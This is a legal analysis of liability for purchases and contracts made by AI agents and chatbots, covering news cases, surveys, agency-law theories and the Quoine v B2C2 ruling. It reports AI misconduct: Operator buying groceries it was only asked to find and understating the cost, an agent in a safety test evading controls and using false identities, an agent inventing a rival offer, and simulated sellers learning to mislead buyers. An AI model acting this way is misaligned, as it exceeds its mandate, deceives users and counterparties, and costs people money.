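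A more difficult case arose in 2026, when Zack Giacomelli asked BMW Toronto whether it would buy back his 2021 BMW X3. The dealership's chatbot, Quinn, offered him C$27,162.79 by text message. According to Carscoops, Giacomelli did not know that Quinn was a chatbot. The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* reports that he then asked for C$28,000, and that Quinn said this "sounds reasonable" and suggested he come in at 3:30 that day to "lock in" the deal. Moments later, a sales consultant phoned to withdraw the offer and explained that Quinn was a chatbot.

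Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) explains that the chatbot had confused the amount Giacomelli still owed on his car loan with the price the dealer would pay. The offer was about C$7,000 too high. The dealer honoured the original figure, though not the C$28,000, after the broadcaster CBC contacted it.

An offer of C$27,000 for a car worth perhaps C$20,000 was generous but not absurd, so a plea of unilateral mistake would have depended on what Giacomelli had noticed. The offer matched his loan balance to the cent, which might have made him suspicious but might equally have looked like an offer to take over his debt. The dealer could also have argued that a deal he still had to "lock in" was not final. The Autopian thought the law was on Giacomelli's side and cited the 2024 ruling that held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's statements. No court considered the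 BMW offer, and the dealer may have paid just to end the bad publicity.

Customers do not always do so well. Jason Wagner booked a $3,519 holiday in Mexico through Expedia after its chatbot told him he could cancel within 24 hours for a full refund. He cancelled and got back only half, according to Elliott Confidential's *When a chatbot makes a mistake, do you have to pay?*. Wagner complained that the chatbot had misstated the terms, whereas Giacomelli wanted the dealer to pay a price it had offered.

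### Purchases that users did not request

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at *The Washington Post*, found that an AI agent had spent his money without permission. He was testing Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser. In a column that the NZ Herald republished, he says that he asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He gave it his address and logged it in to grocery delivery services, forgetting that they had his credit card details.

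Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then bought a dozen for $13.19 through the delivery service Instacart. A tip, a priority charge and other fees brought the total to $31.43, but Operator told Fowler that he had spent $19.68. He learned of the purchase from an alert on his phone.

OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase. The company admitted the agent's mistake and promised stricter checks, but Fowler's column mentions no refund. Fowler had asked only for a search, so the purchase was outside the agent's mandate. But Instacart received an order from his own account, with his saved card. OpenAI now says that ChatGPT will ask permission before it buys anything, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people, though OpenAI acknowledges that risks remain.

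Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) reports that a trading bot sent someone $250,000 when it should have sent a small tip. The payment was a gift, and a recipient who had promised nothing in return would have had a weaker claim to keep the money than a shop that had delivered eggs.

Agents have also evaded controls and deceived outsiders in settings unrelated to shopping. In the most serious case from a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent used false identities to pressure someone outside the test. The person refused its request, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

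### Whom users hold responsible

Most consumers do not think they should be held responsible for an agent's mistakes. In early 2026, Riskified, which sells fraud prevention to online retailers, asked consumers whom they would hold responsible for a purchase by an agent that was, according to Forkast, "unauthorized or erroneous". Of those surveyed, 50.8% chose the AI platform, 23.2% chose the retailer or brand, and 18.7% were willing to accept responsibility themselves.

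The survey question combines two different situations. Fowler had asked his agent only to search for eggs, so the purchase was unauthorised. The agent that bought the second snowboard had permission to buy but made an error. Someone could reasonably blame the provider for the eggs and accept the snowboard as bad luck, but the survey allowed only one answer for both.

Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports on the research company's April 2026 survey of online adults in the United States, Britain and Canada. They, too, expected the AI platform to be held responsible when an agent makes a mistake with a purchase. Three-quarters were uncomfortable letting an agent buy and pay on its own, even if they could set spending limits in advance.

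Banks will usually treat an AI agent's wrong purchase as the customer's own if the customer authorised the agent to act, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*. One in seven people in Britain fears that an AI agent could get them into legal trouble, according to TechRadar's *‘You could be responsible for what your AI does’*.

### Mistakes that nobody counts

These incidents don't show how often agents go wrong, because nobody knows how many similar purchases went well. Five bad orders would be alarming among 1,000 but trivial among 100 million. Surveys of use don't supply that total. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the fraud-prevention company SEON found that 68% of 2,026 American adults used an AI agent at least once a week, but that figure covers any personal task. Half of the respondents were uncomfortable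 with an agent using their card, even for a purchase they had requested.

In a survey by the advertising company Horizon Media, consumers reported negative experiences with automated purchases 40% of the time, but 90% were satisfied with AI-assisted shopping overall, according to Chain Store Age. The 40% figure is not an error rate, because a "negative experience" could be anything from a late parcel to an unauthorised payment. Project Deal included 186 deals, but Anthropic chose to describe the snowboard deal and did not count how many deals the employees regretted.

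Strange cases are also more likely to become public. Journalists are more likely to write about a car for $1 than about someone paying $2.45 too much for a used book. Fowler had a newspaper column, and Giacomelli went to a national broadcaster. Incident databases that rely on news reports have the same bias, so the number of entries about shopping agents depends partly on how interesting journalists find them.

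Many losses go unnoticed by the people who bear them. Operator gave Fowler a total that was $11.75 too low, and he might have believed it until he checked his statement if his card issuer had not alerted him within minutes. Nothing alerted the employees with Haiku agents that their bicycle or ruby could have sold for more.

Other mistakes end in a private settlement. A firm whose agent had ordered 200 office chairs instead of 20 would probably phone the supplier, which might take back 180 to keep a customer. A provider might refund a $31 grocery bill because arguing about it would cost more. Neither company would have much reason to publicise the settlement, and no judge would have to decide who was liable. The dispute over Quinn's text messages made the national news, but because BMW Toronto paid, no court ruled on whether the messages had created a contract.

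## Legal theories of why and how far the user is bound

Because BMW Toronto honoured the offer its chatbot made by text message, nobody had to explain why the offer should bind the dealer. Legal scholars have three main explanations: they treat the agent as the user's tool, apply the rules for human agents, or compare the user to someone who signs a document and lets another person fill it in. Under all three, the firm is the buyer if its agent orders 20 chairs at €190, but the explanations differ on orders the firm would have refused.

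### The agent as the user's tool

Seng and Tan rely on what they call the instrumentality principle, under which anything a person does through an instrument counts as that person's own act. In an example they borrow from the American restatement of agency law, a man trains his dog to fetch beer from the local shop and pays the shop later. If the dog sets off one day without a command, the man still owes for the beer. The dog's authority does not matter, because the man bought the beer through the dog.

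The comments to the American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act apply the same idea to software. They describe a program as a tool with no "independent volition", whose user is responsible for the results.

On this account, the firm ordered 200 chairs in case 1, made up a rival offer in case 2 and placed three orders in case 3. The €4,000 limit makes no difference at this stage, just as a buyer who types 200 instead of 20 has still ordered 200. The firm can then try to undo the contract. Seng and Tan cite a Singapore case in which an online shop's software confirmed orders for laser printers at mistakenly low prices. The court held that the confirmations created contracts, but set those contracts aside for unilateral mistake.

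In *Spirits in the Material World*, an early study of contracts made by software, Kerr (1999) warned that if the law treats the agent's message as the user's own, a court may conclude that the user made no mistake. A supplier that knew the firm did not want 200 chairs could then still hold it to the order.

A court can treat the agent's order as the user's own act and still let the user plead mistake, since a typing error is the typist's own act and typists can plead mistake. But a court can ask what a typist meant to write, whereas the firm had no thoughts about this particular order, only a general belief that its agent would buy 20 chairs. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute over trading software, the Singapore courts looked at what the programmer had known, but no programmer chooses the quantity in a language model's order.

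Critics of the tool account object that a tool does not choose. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2019) distinguished "passive" software, which relays terms a person chose, from "active" software, which decides the terms itself. A fax machine that sends "200" repeats what somebody wrote, whereas a language model generates the number.

Seng and Tan reply that software can surprise people without having aims of its own. They cite the first Ariane 5 rocket, which veered off course 37 seconds after launch because of a software bug. They also cite AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that commentators first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. In both cases, people had set the software's goals and limits.

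That is a good answer to a firm that blames the agent as if it were somebody else, but a weaker reason to make the firm pay for everything unexpected the agent does. Unlike the dog's owner, who trained the dog, the chair firm rents an agent that a provider trained. Seng and Tan would make users liable for harm outside contract only if the users were careless in choosing, testing, operating or monitoring the software. Liability for a contract price doesn't depend on carelessness, so even a careful firm would owe €38,000 unless it could undo the deal.

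Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who developed an agency theory for software, objected that the tool account puts all errors on the user. As Seng and Tan report, they distinguished three kinds:

- A specification error occurs when the user gives the wrong instruction, such as typing 200.
- An induction error occurs when the agent uses its discretion to make a deal the user objects to.
- A malfunction error occurs when faulty software or hardware stops a correct instruction from working.

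Chopra and White would have the user bear losses from specification errors. The user or the counterparty would initially bear losses from the other two types of error, but could recover them from the agent's operator.

Seng and Tan answer with the example of an eBay auction. In their view, the bidder, the seller and eBay each have a program acting for them. eBay built and runs all three, so it is responsible for malfunctions even if every program is a tool. This answer works less well in the chairs example, because the provider supplies only the firm's agent and has no dealings with the supplier. The firm would have to pay first and then seek recourse.

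Language models also make these categories harder to tell apart. Suppose the firm had written "20 chairs for 10 rooms" and the agent ordered 200. Lawyers could disagree over whether this was an unclear instruction, a poor use of discretion or a malfunction.

### Rules borrowed from human agents

Under agency law, a principal must perform a contract that a human agent made with actual or apparent authority, or that the principal later ratified (approved).

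Actual authority covers what the principal told the agent to do and whatever else the agent could reasonably take the instruction to include. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine an assistant who must get an urgent document to another city by nine the next morning and picks a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. The assistant probably had authority to choose the $150 courier, since the employer stressed the urgency and named no service. The chair agent could similarly accept a €60 delivery charge, bringing the total to €3,860. It had no actual authority to buy 180 extra chairs, or to buy the same 20 again.

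The usual test for an ambiguous instruction is what the agent reasonably believed it meant, which is hard to apply to software. A court could instead consider how a sensible human assistant would have read the instruction. Kerr thought in 1999 that ambiguous instructions would not arise in electronic commerce, because people programmed the devices. They are common now that users write to agents in ordinary language.

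In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify such problems. In one example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, without specifying the platform, goods, customers or methods. A human agent would have to interpret the request reasonably and might have to ask questions. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about what their users want, so that they ask more often.

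According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), apparent authority (also called ostensible authority) requires that the principal's own words or conduct represented that the agent had authority, and that the third party reasonably relied on this. An agent therefore can't create apparent authority by announcing that it may buy 200 chairs. But if a firm connected the agent to its account with a supplier and paid for earlier orders, that conduct would support the supplier's belief that the agent was authorized to place similar ones.

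In case 1, the result depends on the customer. An order for 200 chairs may look normal from a firm that runs conference centres, but a supplier that knows its customer has 12 employees has reason to check. In case 3, the supplier can reasonably rely on the first order but has less reason to rely on each identical order that follows within minutes.

These rules extend beyond England and the United States. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that India has had a similar rule in its Contract Act since 1872. German law also protects people who reasonably trust an appearance of authority. Still, *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) criticizes writers on AI agents for relying heavily on the common law and leaving out civil, religious and customary law.

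The firm can ratify an order even if the agent had no authority to place it. It has probably done so if it unpacks and uses the 60 chairs in case 3. It usually has to accept or reject an order as a whole, so it could not keep 20 of the 200 chairs in case 1 and return the rest.

Ratification also lets the firm gamble on the price of chairs, by approving the order if the price rises and disowning it if the price falls. American law limits this by blocking ratification once the supplier has withdrawn, or once circumstances have changed so much that holding the supplier to the deal would be unfair. English law protects the supplier less, because the Court of Appeal held in *Bolton Partners v Lambert* (1889) that a principal could ratify even after the other side had tried to withdraw.

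Kerr describes the same problem in Roman law. A slave could make a contract that bound the other party to the slave's master, but the master was bound only if he had authorised it beforehand. A master could exploit this by sending out slaves with no specific authority and holding other people to deals that he was free to refuse. Kerr found no evidence that this was common, but offers the rule as an example of what to avoid.

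The main objection to using agency law is that software cannot owe duties or pay damages. A human agent must be loyal and careful, and can lose money or a job for failing to be. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says an AI agent "can owe nothing", so the duties have to fall on someone else, such as the business that deploys it. Kolt adds that threats and rewards suit agents who know what to do but may not want to do it. AI agents often fail because they cannot do the task, which a penalty would not fix.

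Kerr replied to part of this objection by distinguishing the agent's duties to the principal from the agent's power to bind the principal to others. Agency law governs both, but a dispute over a chair order concerns only the power to bind. Children can bind an adult even to contracts they could not make for themselves. Seng and Tan respond that a child must at least understand enough to agree to act as an agent, which software cannot do.

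Scholz (2017), in *Algorithmic Contracts*, calls such software a "constructive agent", meaning that courts should apply agency rules to the contract without treating the software as a person. Desai and Riedl also accept agency law only as an analogy, and would use it mainly as a list of harms for software engineers to prevent.

Kerr's reply works when the agent has authority, but less well when it has none. A counterparty can sue a human agent who lacked authority for breaking an implied promise that the authority existed. Seng and Tan point out that software can't make such a promise. If the user had to pay instead, the user would be both agent and principal, and if the developer had to pay, software companies would become agents in their customers' deals.

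So if a court finds that the chair agent lacked authority, the supplier may have to collect 180 or 200 chairs at its own expense, with nobody to recover the money from. A limit on authority is therefore harsher on people who deal with software than on those who deal with a human agent who can pay.

A similar gap appears when the agent hides whom it acts for. Desai and Riedl explain that a human agent who does this becomes a party to the contract, which gives the counterparty someone to sue. If the agent is software, the counterparty has to find the user. To encourage openness, Kerr would apply the traditional rule that a principal whose existence was hidden cannot ratify an unauthorised deal.

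### The user who signs a blank document

Suppose the firm's owner had signed a cheque without an amount and told a messenger to write €4,000, but the messenger wrote €38,000. English, American and German law all distinguish between an innocent person who later relies on the cheque and one who knew what the messenger had done.

In England, the Bills of Exchange Act 1882 requires whoever completes the document to follow the signer's authority strictly. If they do not, the signer can generally refuse to pay, unless the document has passed to a "holder in due course". This is someone who took it in good faith, for value and without notice of the problem, when it looked complete and regular. Such a holder can enforce it as though the messenger had obeyed. A careless holder still counts as acting in good faith if they were honest.

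In English law, the original payee of a cheque cannot be a holder in due course, so a supplier in that position has to rely on other rules. In *Lloyds Bank v Cooke* (1907), a man signed a blank paper and his associate filled it in as a promise to pay the bank more than the two had agreed. The Court of Appeal held the signer to the larger sum because the bank had lent money in reliance on the document. English judges treat ordinary contracts similarly. In *United Dominions Trust v Western* (1976), a car buyer signed a finance form and left the dealer to fill in the figures. The dealer entered the wrong ones, but the court still held the buyer liable to the innocent finance company.

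The American rules are in the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have enacted with some variations. Someone who takes a wrongly completed cheque for value, in good faith and without notice, can enforce it as completed. This can include the original payee. Good faith requires honesty and adherence to reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. A promise counts as value only to the extent that the person has performed it.

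Under the German Cheques Act, the signer has to pay on a wrongly completed cheque unless the holder acquired it in bad faith or with gross negligence. The Federal Court of Justice has extended a Civil Code rule on written powers of attorney to other documents signed in blank. Someone who deliberately hands over such a document is bound by the completed text toward a person who trusted it, unless that person knew or should have known of the abuse.

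The comparison with the chair order is close in several respects. The firm gave the agent the means to complete an order in the firm's name, the agent wrote 200, and the supplier saw a finished order. By analogy, a supplier that honestly but carelessly ignored the size of the order could pass the English test for a holder in due course but fail the American or German one. If the firm discovered the error before the supplier had shipped anything, the American rule on value would give the supplier little protection.

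Kerr also compares users to people who sign contracts without reading them. English law generally holds such people to the terms because others reasonably rely on a signature, whatever the signer had in mind. Kerr admits that the comparison is weaker when two machines make the deal, because no person relies on anything then. But the supplier's staff do rely on the order later, when they load the lorry.

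The blank cheque analogy fits case 3 badly. Giving an agent access to an account is more like handing over a book of signed blank cheques, because the agent can keep ordering until somebody stops it, whereas a messenger can fill in a blank cheque only once.

The firm may also object that it left no blank, because it entered €4,000 and reasonably expected the software to keep to that figure. *London Joint Stock Bank v Macmillan* (1918) may then be a better comparison. A clerk got his employer to sign a cheque for £2 with empty space around the figure, then changed it to £120. The House of Lords made the employer bear the loss because he had drawn the cheque carelessly. By that reasoning, a court would ask whether the firm had left an obvious gap, for example by limiting each order but not the total.

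A more basic objection is that a finished cheque has an amount and a payee, while an open mandate may have neither. The user who asked an agent for meetings at Davos named no sum or recipient. One reply is that a blank cheque also lacks these details when the owner signs it, and the law still protects an innocent holder. The original English Act set a ceiling for bills of exchange payable at a later date. These needed a tax stamp that rose with the amount, and a signature on blank stamped paper authorised completion only for an amount "the stamp will cover". Cheques, which carried a flat one-penny stamp, had no such ceiling.

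A cheque also obliges the signer only to pay money. An agent can agree to cover the other side's losses, renew a subscription every year or give up a right to sue. A signed blank contract is a better comparison for such terms, but someone who signs a blank finance form still knows what kind of deal it is. An agent with a vague mandate may choose the kind of deal as well as its terms.

Oliver, whom Gilbert + Tobin quote, argues that anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts makes an "open offer" on whatever terms the program proposes. Under this theory, judges do not have to ask what the software believed or intended. Scholz objects that vague instructions do not show enough intention to support a contractual promise.

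*Acting with AI* applies the law on civil wrongs to the Davos example and offers a compromise. A user who knowingly gave the agent blanket power to make contracts or payments might share responsibility for the loss. The developer or deployer might also be liable if the software had no spending cap or confirmation step. This would help to decide who finally pays, but not whether the organisers at Davos have a binding sponsorship contract.

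### The chair orders compared

The table assumes that the supplier is honest and does not know about the firm's instructions.

| Order | Tool | Human-agent rules | Signed blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: 200 chairs | The firm is the buyer and may plead mistake | The firm is the buyer if 200 looked like an order the agent could place | The firm is the buyer, unless the size should have alerted the supplier under the stricter tests |
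| Case 2: invented rival offer | The firm made the statement | The firm answers for it if the agent had authority to negotiate | No answer, because these rules concern what the document contains |
| Case 3: three orders | The firm bought 60 chairs and may plead mistake | The firm bought the first 20; the rest depend on how the repeats looked | A poor fit, because one blank allows only one completion |

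The theories also differ in who has to prove what. If the agent is treated as a tool, the firm using it has to show grounds for escaping the contract. Under agency law, the supplier usually has to show that the agent had actual or apparent authority. Under the American rules on incomplete cheques, the signer has to prove that the other person filled in the document without authority. The burden of proof may decide the case when the only evidence is a large order and an incomplete log.

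### Making the agent a legal person

Some writers have proposed a fourth route, in which the agent would have rights and duties of its own, as companies do. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a legal status for autonomous robots, with registration and compulsory insurance. Kerr saw one commercial argument for the idea. It may be unfair to hold a user responsible for a device's offer that nobody could have foreseen, and treating the device as a separate person would free the user from that responsibility.

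Kerr also asked who or what that person would be, since an agent may consist of programs on several machines that different companies maintain, and it may change from one task to the next. Seng and Tan add that a company's creditors can check its published share capital and sometimes its audited accounts before trusting it. If the chair agent became a legal person with no money, the supplier's €38,000 claim would be worthless. If it had a fund or insurance, lawmakers would still have to decide whether the user, the provider or the counterparties should pay for it.

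According to Gilbert + Tobin, the Canadian commentator Mortimer fears that companies would use such systems as scapegoats. Air Canada tried something similar in *Moffatt v Air Canada* by arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal rejected this.

### False statements that no person knew about

In case 2, suppose the invented rival offer brought the price down from €190 to €170 per chair. The firm pays €3,400 for 20 chairs, €400 less than the supplier would otherwise have charged. Nobody at the firm knew that the agent had mentioned a rival.

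Courts treat only some untruths in a negotiation as misrepresentations. Calling a price "fair", for example, is usually an opinion. In *Vernon v Keys* (1810), an English court refused to compensate a seller whose buyer had falsely claimed that his partners would pay no more. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had obtained a higher rent by inventing a rival's offer. An agent that conceals how much its user would pay may therefore be doing no more than ordinary haggling, but one that invents a competitor's quote is probably going further.

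The supplier then has to show that the statement counts as the firm's. It does on the tool account, and usually does under agency law if the agent had authority to negotiate. Browne Jacobson think English courts could probably attribute the statement to the user, but question whether someone can "make" a statement without being aware of it. The firm is in a weak position to argue that it did not make the statement, since it wants to keep the resulting discount.

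If the statement is the firm's, the supplier can usually undo the contract even though nobody lied. English law allows this for innocent misrepresentations. In the United States, a party can usually undo a contract if it justifiably relied on a false statement that was fraudulent or material (important enough to influence a reasonable person). The supplier would return the €3,400 and take back the chairs.

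It could lose this right if it waited too long, if it confirmed the deal after learning the truth, or if the firm had already resold the chairs to an innocent buyer. An English court can award damages instead of undoing the contract, which may suit both sides when the chairs are already in use.

Damages for fraud are harder to get. English law requires someone who knew that the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), an estate agent innocently made false statements about a bungalow whose owner knew of its defects. The Court of Appeal refused to find fraud by combining the agent's statements with the owner's knowledge when neither had committed fraud individually. In case 2 there is even less to combine, because no human made the statement or knew that it was false. The position would change if the firm had told the AI agent to invent offers,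 or had seen it do so before and let it continue.

The supplier might argue that the agent itself knew. Principals often have to answer for what their human agents know, and a log might show that the agent had searched for cheaper chairs and found none. But according to Kolt, what such a system "knows" and whether it reports this accurately are open scientific questions. The log would prove that the information was available to the agent, but would not prove dishonesty.

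The supplier does not need to prove fraud under England's Misrepresentation Act 1967. A party whose false statement led to the contract owes damages unless it can prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement and did believe it until the contract was made. On a literal reading, the chair firm fails this test because it cannot prove that it believed in a rival offer it had never heard of. It would owe about €400 unless it persuaded the court that the Act does not cover statements that no person made.

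Some American courts award damages for an innocent misrepresentation in a sale, usually limited to the difference in value between what the victim gave and received. Others require at least negligence, which would shift the dispute to how the firm chose and supervised its agent.

Under German law, a victim of deceit can undo the contract, and courts also count it as deceit when someone asserts something "into the blue", with no factual basis. A hallucination fits that description fairly well, but the rule assumes a human speaker. The supplier could also claim damages for fault during negotiations. The Civil Code makes parties responsible for the fault of people they use as helpers, and German lawyers disagree about whether this rule should extend to software.

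The provider may have known more than the user. *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing*, by Coyle, discusses providers that mislead customers, for example by promising to carry out a request while knowingly using a system that favours more profitable purchases. This could be fraud, though Coyle expects such cases to be rare. The fraud would give the user a claim against the provider, but it would not show that the user had deceived the supplier.

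### Limits that the counterparty cannot see

A private limit on an agent's authority usually does not affect a counterparty that had no reason to know of it. In *Watteau v Fenwick* (1893), the owner of an English beerhouse had forbidden his manager to buy cigars on credit. The manager bought them anyway from a seller who took him for the owner. The court made the owner pay, because buying cigars was a normal part of running such a business. Lawyers have criticised the decision because the seller did not know the owner existed and so could not have relied on anything he did. The chair supplier has a better claim than the cigar seller, because it knows it is dealing with the firm.

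German commercial law has a stricter rule for one kind of representative, the *Prokurist*, whom a merchant appoints with broad powers set by statute. The merchant can forbid the *Prokurist* to make deals above a certain amount, but is generally still bound if the *Prokurist* makes such a deal with an outsider.

Both rules put the risk on the person who can reduce it. The firm can tell the supplier that orders above €4,000 need the owner's signature, but the supplier cannot discover a setting in the firm's software. If private limits did bind suppliers, a firm could also claim after every bad deal that it had set one.

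The principle can apply even when the agent had no permission to buy. Geoffrey Fowler asked his agent only to search for eggs, but he had logged it in to an account with a saved card. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, principals who want to escape a deal typically argue that there was no agency relationship or that the agent exceeded its authority. Someone who gave the agent access to the account will struggle with the first argument, and the second may fail against a shop that saw an ordinary order from a known customer. Fowler could answer that letting software browse a shop is different from telling the shop that the software may buy.

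A limit on the agent's authority protects the user once the counterparty knows about it. If the chair firm has written to the supplier about its €4,000 rule, the supplier cannot rely on an order for €38,000. The outcome is less clear if the agent reveals the limit while bargaining, as some agents did in the experiments. Buyers often claim they can't pay more, and sellers often don't believe them. A supplier that hears "our budget is €4,000" and later receives an order for €4,500 could reasonably think the first figure was a bluff. "I may not spend more than €4,000 without approval" is much better evidence for the firm, because it describes the agent's authority and not just the firm's wishes. A supplier that planted an instruction to exceed the limit cannot claim it relied on the order innocently.

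In case 3, the firm's chances depend partly on where the agent placed the orders. A single supplier might suspect duplicates, but if the agent placed them with three suppliers, each saw one normal order for €3,800. All three can probably enforce their contracts, leaving the firm owing €11,400 for 60 chairs.

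## What courts have decided

The most detailed judgment on a bad deal between computer programs predates today's AI agents. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), two programs had traded cryptocurrency at an absurd price. The Singapore Court of Appeal split four to one on whether the trades had to stand.

### Ether at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where customers could swap one cryptocurrency for another. It also traded there itself, so that customers would usually find someone to deal with. B2C2, an English company, did the same on a smaller scale. In April 2017 one ether cost about 0.04 bitcoin. Things then went wrong over six days:

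1. On 13 April, Quoine changed the passwords for several systems but forgot to make the matching changes to its own trading program. This program took prices from other exchanges and did about 98% of the market-making on the platform. Cut off from those prices, it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. An alert should have reported the problem, but it was off.
2. Over the next few days, customers' trades used up most of the existing orders.
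3. On 19 April, the platform's software checked the accounts of two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, who had borrowed ether from Quoine. It valued their positions against the few remaining orders and calculated that they might not be able to repay. It then automatically placed orders for them to buy ether at the best price available.
4. B2C2's software normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the platform. When it found too few, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had programmed this "deep price" so that the software would always have a number to work with.
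5. The forced orders bought the cheaper ether first and then matched B2C2's offers at 9.99999 or 10 bitcoin, about 250 times the market price.

In 13 trades, Pulsar and Tomita bought about 309 ether for 3,092.5 bitcoin. At the usual price, the ether would have cost about 12.4 bitcoin. They did not have the money, and Pulsar owned only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the platform did not check whether a customer could cover a forced trade.

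Quoine's chief technical officer found out the next day and reversed the trades, with strong encouragement from Pulsar. B2C2 sued Quoine for breach of contract, because filled orders were "irreversible" under the exchange's terms. Quoine pointed to a warning on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the judges found that the warning was not part of the contract.

Quoine's main remaining defence was unilateral mistake. It argued that Pulsar and Tomita's contracts with B2C2 were invalid because the two had believed they were buying at close to the market price. The judges assumed, without deciding, that Quoine could rely on a mistake its customers had made.

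### What the programmer knew

Singapore law has two versions of unilateral mistake. If the other side actually knew of a mistake about a fundamental term, there is no contract. If the other side didn't know but should have, a court can set the contract aside only if that side also behaved unconscionably. The judges noted that English law probably lacks the second version, so a mistaken buyer in England may have to prove that the seller actually knew of the mistake.

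Neither version fits a trade between programs well, since nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority first held that the contracts were formed when one program accepted the other's offer, even though no person knew the terms. An English court had reached a similar result in 2007 for insurers whose software issued policies that the insurers had not yet seen.

The majority then looked for a person whose knowledge could count as B2C2's. They chose the programmer, Boonen, because B2C2's software was deterministic. It always produced the same output from the same input, so the judges could trace any price it offered back to something he had written.

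The court asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that an offer at 10 bitcoin would "only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake", and whether he had set the price to take advantage of that. It considered the period from when he wrote the program until the programs made the contracts. The test therefore covers a programmer who starts out innocent, later learns of a mistake and lets the software keep running to profit from it.

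Boonen passed the test. He had first used a very high fallback price, then cut it to 50 bitcoin and finally to 10. The trial judge accepted that his main aims were to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, and that he had not thought trades at that price were a real possibility. He knew nothing of Quoine's password problem until the trades were over. At 6.15 the next morning he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", but the contracts had already been made, so the majority gave the email little weight.

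The majority also doubted that there had been the right kind of mistake. Both programs had done what their designers intended. Pulsar and Tomita had wrongly assumed that the platform would work properly, which is a mistake about the circumstances of a deal, not its terms. The judges compared them to a buyer who accepts a high price because a third party lied to him. The buyer still has to pay if the seller had nothing to do with the lie.

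Quoine therefore lost on the contract claim, with the amount of damages left for later. The trial judge had refused to make it hand over the bitcoin itself because the price had risen so much that this would have caused substantial hardship. By the same reasoning, an online marketplace that cancels an obviously wrong order may break its contract with the seller if its terms say orders are final.

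### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former British Supreme Court judge, would have let Quoine reverse the trades. He agreed that there was no mistake about a term in the strict sense, but thought that Singapore's more flexible rules of equity could deal with the problem. His test was whether every reasonable trader who knew what had happened would have concluded that the trades resulted from a major error. Boonen's email showed that he had recognised the error as soon as he saw the trades.

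Mance, who called computers "outworkers, not overlords", objected that the majority had set Quoine an impossible test. Because Boonen could not have foreseen these particular trades, Quoine had to show that every conceivable trade at 10 bitcoin would be a mistake. This test left out market conditions on the night, which are usually the best evidence of whether a price is wrong.

He did not think that Quoine's carelessness should decide the case, because a mouse eating a cable could have caused the same breakdown. To protect outsiders, he would have let a court refuse to undo the original trade if B2C2's software had already resold the bitcoin to an innocent buyer. The software had sold almost a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges before the trade was reversed, but nobody argued that these sales should prevent the reversal.

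The majority replied that the traders had chosen to let programs deal for them and had not bargained for a right to review the results, so a court should not give them "another last look".

That reply makes sense for prices that are merely bad, because traders could not plan if every sharp overnight move led to an argument about what a reasonable person would have thought the next morning. The reply is less persuasive for a price 250 times too high, which both sides recognised as an error within hours. Under Mance's approach, courts would still have to decide whether a price 10 times or twice the usual one was also obviously wrong.

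### A language model has no deep price

The majority's test depends on finding someone who chose the price, as Boonen chose 10 bitcoin. Suppose the chair supplier also uses an AI agent, which accepts the order for 200 chairs from a firm with 12 employees. Nobody at the supplier, the provider or the model's developer decided to accept such orders. The supplier's staff only gave the agent a price list and some instructions. A judge who asks whether any of these people knew that such an order could only be a mistake will usually find that they had not thought about it.

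This could favour whoever automates the most. The judgment quotes an article by Low and Mik, who warned that companies using algorithms might become immune to claims of mistake because nobody there knows about any particular deal. The majority answered that a programmer need only know about a type of mistake, not its details. That answer would cover a supplier that had told its agent to accept apparent typing errors before customers noticed them, but not one whose agent had learned to do this in training. Some simulated sellers learned to mislead buyers in this way when rewarded only for profit.

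A court could look at the person who runs the agent rather than the programmer, since the majority also mentioned "the person running the algorithm". If the supplier's sales manager sees a warning about the order and lets it through, the court could sensibly use the manager's knowledge in place of the programmer's. But the agent may accept the order within seconds, before any manager could see a warning.

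The supplier's agent might write in its log that 200 chairs is probably an error and then accept the order anyway. Because no person had that thought, it would count under the majority's test only if a court treated the agent's text as the supplier's knowledge. The trial judge in *Quoine* deliberately left room for new rules on this question. He expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

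The buying firm also has to show that its mistake was about a term of the contract. The supplier would say that the firm wrongly trusted its software to follow instructions, much as Pulsar and Tomita wrongly trusted the platform. The firm could answer that both programs in *Quoine* worked as intended, whereas its own agent did not. It could also compare the quantity of 200 to the wrong price in the Singapore case about laser printers, which was a mistake about a term. The firm has the stronger argument, since a quantity is as much a term as a price, but no judge in *Quoine* had to consider a program that did not follow its user's instructions.

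The firm could also point to the majority's description of the traders as content to abide by what their programs did, at least "within the ambit of their programmed parameters". An order for €38,000 is outside the firm's €4,000 limit. But a sentence in an agent's instructions is not a parameter in the same sense as a number in a trading program, because the model can fail to follow it. A cap in the payment system is closer to what the judges had in mind. In case 3, the argument about parameters would hurt the firm if its cap applied to each order separately.

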